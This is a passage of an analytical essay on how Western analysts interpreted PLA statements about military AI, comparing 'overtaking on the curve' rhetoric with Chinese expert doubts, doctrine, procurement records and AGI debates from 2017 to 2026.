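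In the first endnote of a 2021 academic article, Kania returned to Liu, citing his October remarks together with the Xinhua article that quoted Xi. Her account of the PLA's goal therefore no longer relied on Liu alone. In a later endnote, she cautioned that she did not consider Chen Hanghui's article, the source for the "battlefield singularity" idea that gave her 2017 report its title, official or entirely authoritative.

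### How the argument reached American officials

Kania's work reached the American government through several channels, not all of which depended on Liu. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force, posted her summary of *Battlefield Singularity* and referred readers to CNAS for the full report. She opens the summary by claiming that China is "starting to catch up" and that leadership in AI may remain contested, a warning that an officer could understand without having read Liu.

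Allen's report also discusses the military revolution, the leapfrog opportunity and the fear of an arms race without drawing on Liu. It relies on Ding Xiangrong, Zeng Yi, official documents and private conversations. In May 2019 a copy appeared on the website of NSI, a company that publishes papers for the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a research series linked to the Pentagon. Liu's remarks were therefore not essential to the case that reached defence officials, although Kania had helped to make the ideas familiar.

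In 2017, Kania testified on a panel about weapons before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She returned on 7 June 2019 for the hearing *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), on a broader panel covering American and Chinese competition in AI across policy, industry and strategy. The commission reported the hearing to the leaders of the Senate and the House later that month.

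Kania spoke about Chinese military innovation, but the other two witnesses gave the commissioners reasons not to treat AI simply as a weapon. According to CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, described AI as a general-purpose technology and recommended changes to immigration policy and work on technical standards. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, said that the United States led in foundational AI, while China had done comparatively well at adopting business applications. If he was right, the United States, which Liu wanted to overtake, still led in the research that later military systems would depend on.

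Allen later worked on speeding up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. He also represented the Pentagon at the 2021 Defense Policy Coordination Talks with the PLA, according to his testimony, published as CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*. There he gave the presentation on how to reduce the risk that military AI would cause an unintended clash or escalation.

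## 2022 to 2026: comparing the words with what the Chinese military has done

In the introduction to his June 2024 CSET report, Bresnick quoted Liu's line about overtaking on the curve as an example of Chinese confidence in military AI. But most of the report is about Chinese experts who doubted that the PLA was ready. American officials were worried about falling behind China, and Bresnick thought analysts had paid too little attention to how Chinese specialists rated their own side. Other researchers were starting to compare statements like Liu's with the PLA's newspaper, its strategy textbook and its purchasing records.

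### What Chinese experts thought was missing

Bresnick searched China's largest database of academic journals for papers from 2020 to 2022 and read 130 on military AI. He focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Officers and researchers from the PLA and its universities wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 had no listed affiliation.

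Several authors worried about training data. China had not fought a war for more than four decades, so it had little combat data, and a model trained on its exercises, which were less intense than real fighting, might make errors in battle. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy added that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Other authors complained of poor sensors, communications links that an enemy could jam, and a lack of common standards, which makes it hard for one service's software to use another's data. Testing was also a problem, since nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Some doubted that people would trust recommendations from a system that could not explain them.

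Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead, but they also tended to think that AI gave the PLA a chance to overtake it. Liu's metaphor of overtaking is consistent with both views.

Bresnick picked the 59 papers because they discussed obstacles, so his sample can't show how common the doubts were. He also treated authors' recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA could damage a career. That is reasonable, but it means any proposal for improvement counts as an admission of weakness. The authors he read may not have known about secret projects, and his sample ends in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. The report is good evidence that not everyone in China shared Liu's optimism, but it is weaker evidence of what the PLA could do by 2024.

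A year earlier, Lee (2023) had made the same contrast in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a study for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg. He credits the remark about overtaking to "the director" of Liu's commission, without naming Liu. His footnote cites a defence ministry press conference of November 2020, which he also cites for an official statement in the same paragraph. The phrase may still have been in use three years after Liu's remarks, or the footnote may be a mistake. Either way, Lee's readers would not learn that Liu had said it in 2017.

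Lee supports the pessimistic view with the Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, a more official source than the journal articles Bresnick cites. In it, the government acknowledged a large gap between the PLA and the world's leading military technology, and warned that rivals might surprise China with new technology. Lee also cites a 2018 Chinese study, which found that the PLA lacked AI tools to process all the information its surveillance equipment was collecting. He describes PLA modernisation as "methodical rather than revolutionary", with official goals set for 2035 and 2050.

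### Few visible weapons

Jacob Stokes, who like Kania worked on China at CNAS, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2024, as she had in 2017 and 2019. In his testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes 2024), he said that China was researching and experimenting widely but that public information about AI systems in service "remains sparse". He added that the PLA had many lethal weapons, but none appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. He mentioned a test of AI for aiming artillery, and the FH-97A, a drone that China was developing to fly alongside crewed aircraft.

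This evidence is lacking partly because software is hard to judge from outside, as Kania had also pointed out. Stokes said AI for support work such as logistics was especially hard to track because satellite images reveal little about it.

Stokes gave four kinds of reasons why the PLA might fall short: technology, people and bureaucracy, political control, and money. Two of them count against the idea of overtaking on a bend. In earlier stages of modernisation, China could imitate or steal foreign technology, but intelligentization requires the much harder work of inventing weapons and ways of using them that no other military has. The PLA's new ships and aircraft will also age, and maintaining them may leave less money for AI. Allen had expected old equipment to hold back China less than the United States.

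Stokes also said that any revolution in military affairs that AI might bring was "still in its infancy, if it happens at all". He expected most changes in the near and medium term to be narrow and gradual, though some later ones could be revolutionary. Even so, he wanted Washington to restrict China's progress in military AI and speed up American progress, partly because China might make a breakthrough in secret. He also supported talks with Beijing, though his expectations for them were modest.

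### Whether the PLA expects too much

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. He found that 132 of them, just over a third, referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Forty discussed AI in military decision-making and 27 discussed unmanned weapons. Smaller numbers covered influencing what people think and tracking events on the battlefield.

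By 2023, the subject Liu had promoted was routine in the PLA's newspaper. The count does not measure how many officers believed in it. Xi had mentioned intelligentization three times at the Party Congress in October 2022, and a newspaper under Party control could be expected to follow him. He had also called for it in his speech at the 2017 congress, though Takagi mistakenly says the concept did not come up there.

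Takagi thinks PLA writers were aware of AI's dangers. They discussed unmanned weapons escaping control, biased training data, unintended first strikes, and wars that escalate faster than politicians can react. Some explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word from patterns in its training text, so it may answer at random about military matters that the text does not cover.

PLA writers remained hopeful because they expected AI to create new forms of war in which many current difficulties would no longer matter. One article compared this to London in the early twentieth century, where manure from 300,000 horses was a serious problem until cars replaced them. They also liked the saying that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them.

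Takagi is wary of this hope. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet and his followers thought that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. But in the Second World War defenders used radar and anti-aircraft guns, and no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. The story about horses has a similar weakness, because people knew only afterwards which problems the car would solve.

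Takagi's other historical example supports the PLA's approach. Germany developed its theory of tank warfare while tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 it defeated France, which had more and better tanks. He therefore ends by urging the United States and its allies to follow Chinese discussions closely, and leaves open whether the PLA is overestimating AI.

Watanabe Yoshikazu, another Japanese analyst, criticises Western researchers more directly. In *中国のAI軍事革命* ("China's AI Military Revolution"), a 2025 article for the *CISTEC Journal*, he says that the PLA was too optimistic about AI around 2018, and that this optimism influenced Kania and others, who wrote with excitement. Watanabe himself had relied on Kania in a 2018 article. His criticism fits the executive summary of *Battlefield Singularity* better than its footnotes, where Kania expressed many doubts. Much of his evidence for China's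 difficulties comes from Bresnick, so it adds little independent support.

Watanabe, however, checks the PLA's progress against a timetable, which Liu never offered. A Chinese paper of February 2017 divided the move to intelligentized warfare into three stages, ending in about 2020, 2030 and 2045. The first involved adding AI to existing equipment and using it to help commanders make decisions, and the second involved highly autonomous unmanned forces. Watanabe judged that in early 2025 the PLA was still in the first stage, about five years late, and would struggle to complete the second by 2030.

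### Signs of real intent

There is good evidence that the PLA wants intelligentized warfare, even if it fails to build the capabilities for it. Its National Defense University included the idea in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a strategy textbook. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the book made it the "dominant paradigm" of future conflict. Lee describes the change more modestly, as a requirement for all the services to develop intelligentized capabilities. On either account, an idea Liu had offered as a forecast was now part of the PLA's teaching on strategy. But a university textbook is not necessarily official doctrine, and in 2024 Bresnick still found no official guidance on the subject.

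Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, calls the new emphasis a "doctrinal bet" that China can narrow the gap by taking more risks. He expects shortages of advanced chips and the PLA's rigid hierarchy to prevent a decisive advantage in the short term. He also assumes that the PLA will be freer than Western militaries to use immature systems. Kania was more cautious in 2020, when she found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined to take people out of decisions.

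Purchasing records are stronger evidence of intent than a textbook, because they show what the PLA was prepared to spend money on. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, then examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for companies to bid on AI-related work in the same two years.

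The PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also sought better ways to detect American ships and submarines, software to predict political unrest, and tools to make deepfakes. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

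Probasco and colleagues conclude that Beijing is "backing up its words with concrete steps in technology acquisition". Their evidence is a much stronger sign of intent than Liu's slogans, but it does not show that the products worked. The researchers say they do not know how well the systems performed or whether the PLA adopted them. Other analysts would find the report's examples hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the report omits references to individual requests.

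In April 2024, the PLA also dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which Stokes had thought controlled most of its AI resources, and set up an Information Support Force to run its networks. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed what *PLA Daily* called "unmanned intelligent forces", though a parade is weak evidence of how vehicles would perform in combat.

In the RAND report *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals with PLA ties. They also looked at news reports, which described PLA units in several regions using AI to manage supplies. They found "only conceptual discussions" of faster combat decisions and of groups of machines that fight together, and no evidence of practical use in either area. Those two areas are the closest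 to the change Liu had predicted in how armies fight.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, agrees that AI is a priority for the PLA. She cautions that outsiders lack the reliable and systematic information they would need to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated it. PLA researchers see AI-assisted command as the next step, and some hope for a "command brain", which Nouwens considers a distant prospect. Her caution applies to optimists and sceptics alike, since missing evidence could mean that the PLA has made little progress or that it is hiding the progress it has made.

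### From "roadblocks" to "delivering"

On 2 March 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published *China's AI Arsenal*, an essay in which Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) sound far more impressed than Bresnick did in his 2024 report. They write that state media may exaggerate what Chinese systems can do, but that "our analysis shows that the PLA is delivering". However, their first example, swarms of drones that can find and attack a target together, is something they say the PLA "is developing", not something it has delivered. The same researchers had been more careful a month earlier, when they said they had no information on performance.

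The tone changed largely because the evidence changed. In 2024 Bresnick studied what Chinese experts had worried about between 2020 and 2022, while in 2026 he and his colleagues studied what the PLA had asked companies to make. The PLA can order better data tools a few years after experts complain of poor data and still not have solved the problem. *China's AI Arsenal* repeats several obstacles from the earlier report, including the PLA's lack of combat experience and of data for training military systems.

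The paper says the United States still leads China in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but that China's experiments will probably keep the gap narrow. It calls for Washington to build prototypes faster and put more AI systems into service.

The essay adds a motive missing from Liu's quoted remarks, which is that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and AI could make up for weak and inexperienced officers. The PLA's own list of "five incapables" includes officers' inability to judge a situation or make operational decisions independently. In 2024 Bresnick's experts distrusted AI, which would be a reason to adopt it slowly. If China's leaders distrust their officers even more, they may adopt AI before it is reliable. Bresnick and his co-authors fear that the PLA could then misread diplomatic or military signals.

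Official statements since the essay have both promoted military AI and set limits on it. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026 that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system". In August, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported on an article in *China Military Science* by the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, who wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. But *PLA Daily* has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise.

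The official vocabulary has changed less than the technology. On 17 November 2026, *PLA Daily* said that a new technological and military revolution was continuing to deepen and was reshaping how forces organise and generate combat power. Liu had used almost the same terms in March 2017, when he said the world was "on the eve" of a technological revolution. The newspaper now treats the revolution as under way, but its use of familiar language is poor evidence that the PLA fights differently.

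### Chinese statements in the debate about AI risk

Analysts also use PLA writings to judge whether China worries about the dangers of military AI, and they disagree. Most of the writers Bresnick cites feared that new technology could encourage pre-emptive strikes, arms races and escalation. Wang and colleagues found little in PLA publications about escalation or about AI acting beyond human control.

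Their search methods may explain part of the difference. Bresnick searched for AI together with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find papers about the risk of war. Wang and colleagues concentrated on weapons and logistics, and could not tell whether PLA researchers lacked interest in escalation or discussed it in classified journals. So neither study settles whether the PLA as a whole is cautious or reckless.

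In arguments over computer chips, American analysts now rely less on generals' forecasts than on records of what the PLA wants to buy. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, partly to limit China's use of AI in military decision-making and autonomous weapons. In April 2026, as a House committee prepared to consider tighter controls, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on PLA procurement documents, which include requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.

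Some Americans also cite competition with China as a reason to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. The recommendation does not mention Liu, whose remarks, as analysts quote them, concern AI in war rather than AGI.

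Two months later, on 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published an article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. They do not mention Liu either, but their outlook resembles his in one respect. They expect AGI to be far more disruptive than existing military AI and urge the PLA to study it to avoid falling behind.

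They are much more explicit than Liu about the risks. They warn that AGI could favour the side that strikes first, create new security dilemmas and start another arms race, and they ask whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. They conclude that AI must remain under human control. Americans could quote their fear of falling behind to argue for a race, or their fear of losing control to argue for talks with China.

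The article shows that senior PLA academics were thinking about AGI, but not that China had a programme to build it. Chinese policy documents are hard to interpret on this point because 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Rong and Hu avoid the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation. In June 2025, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a government-led Chinese race to AGI, though he acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector.
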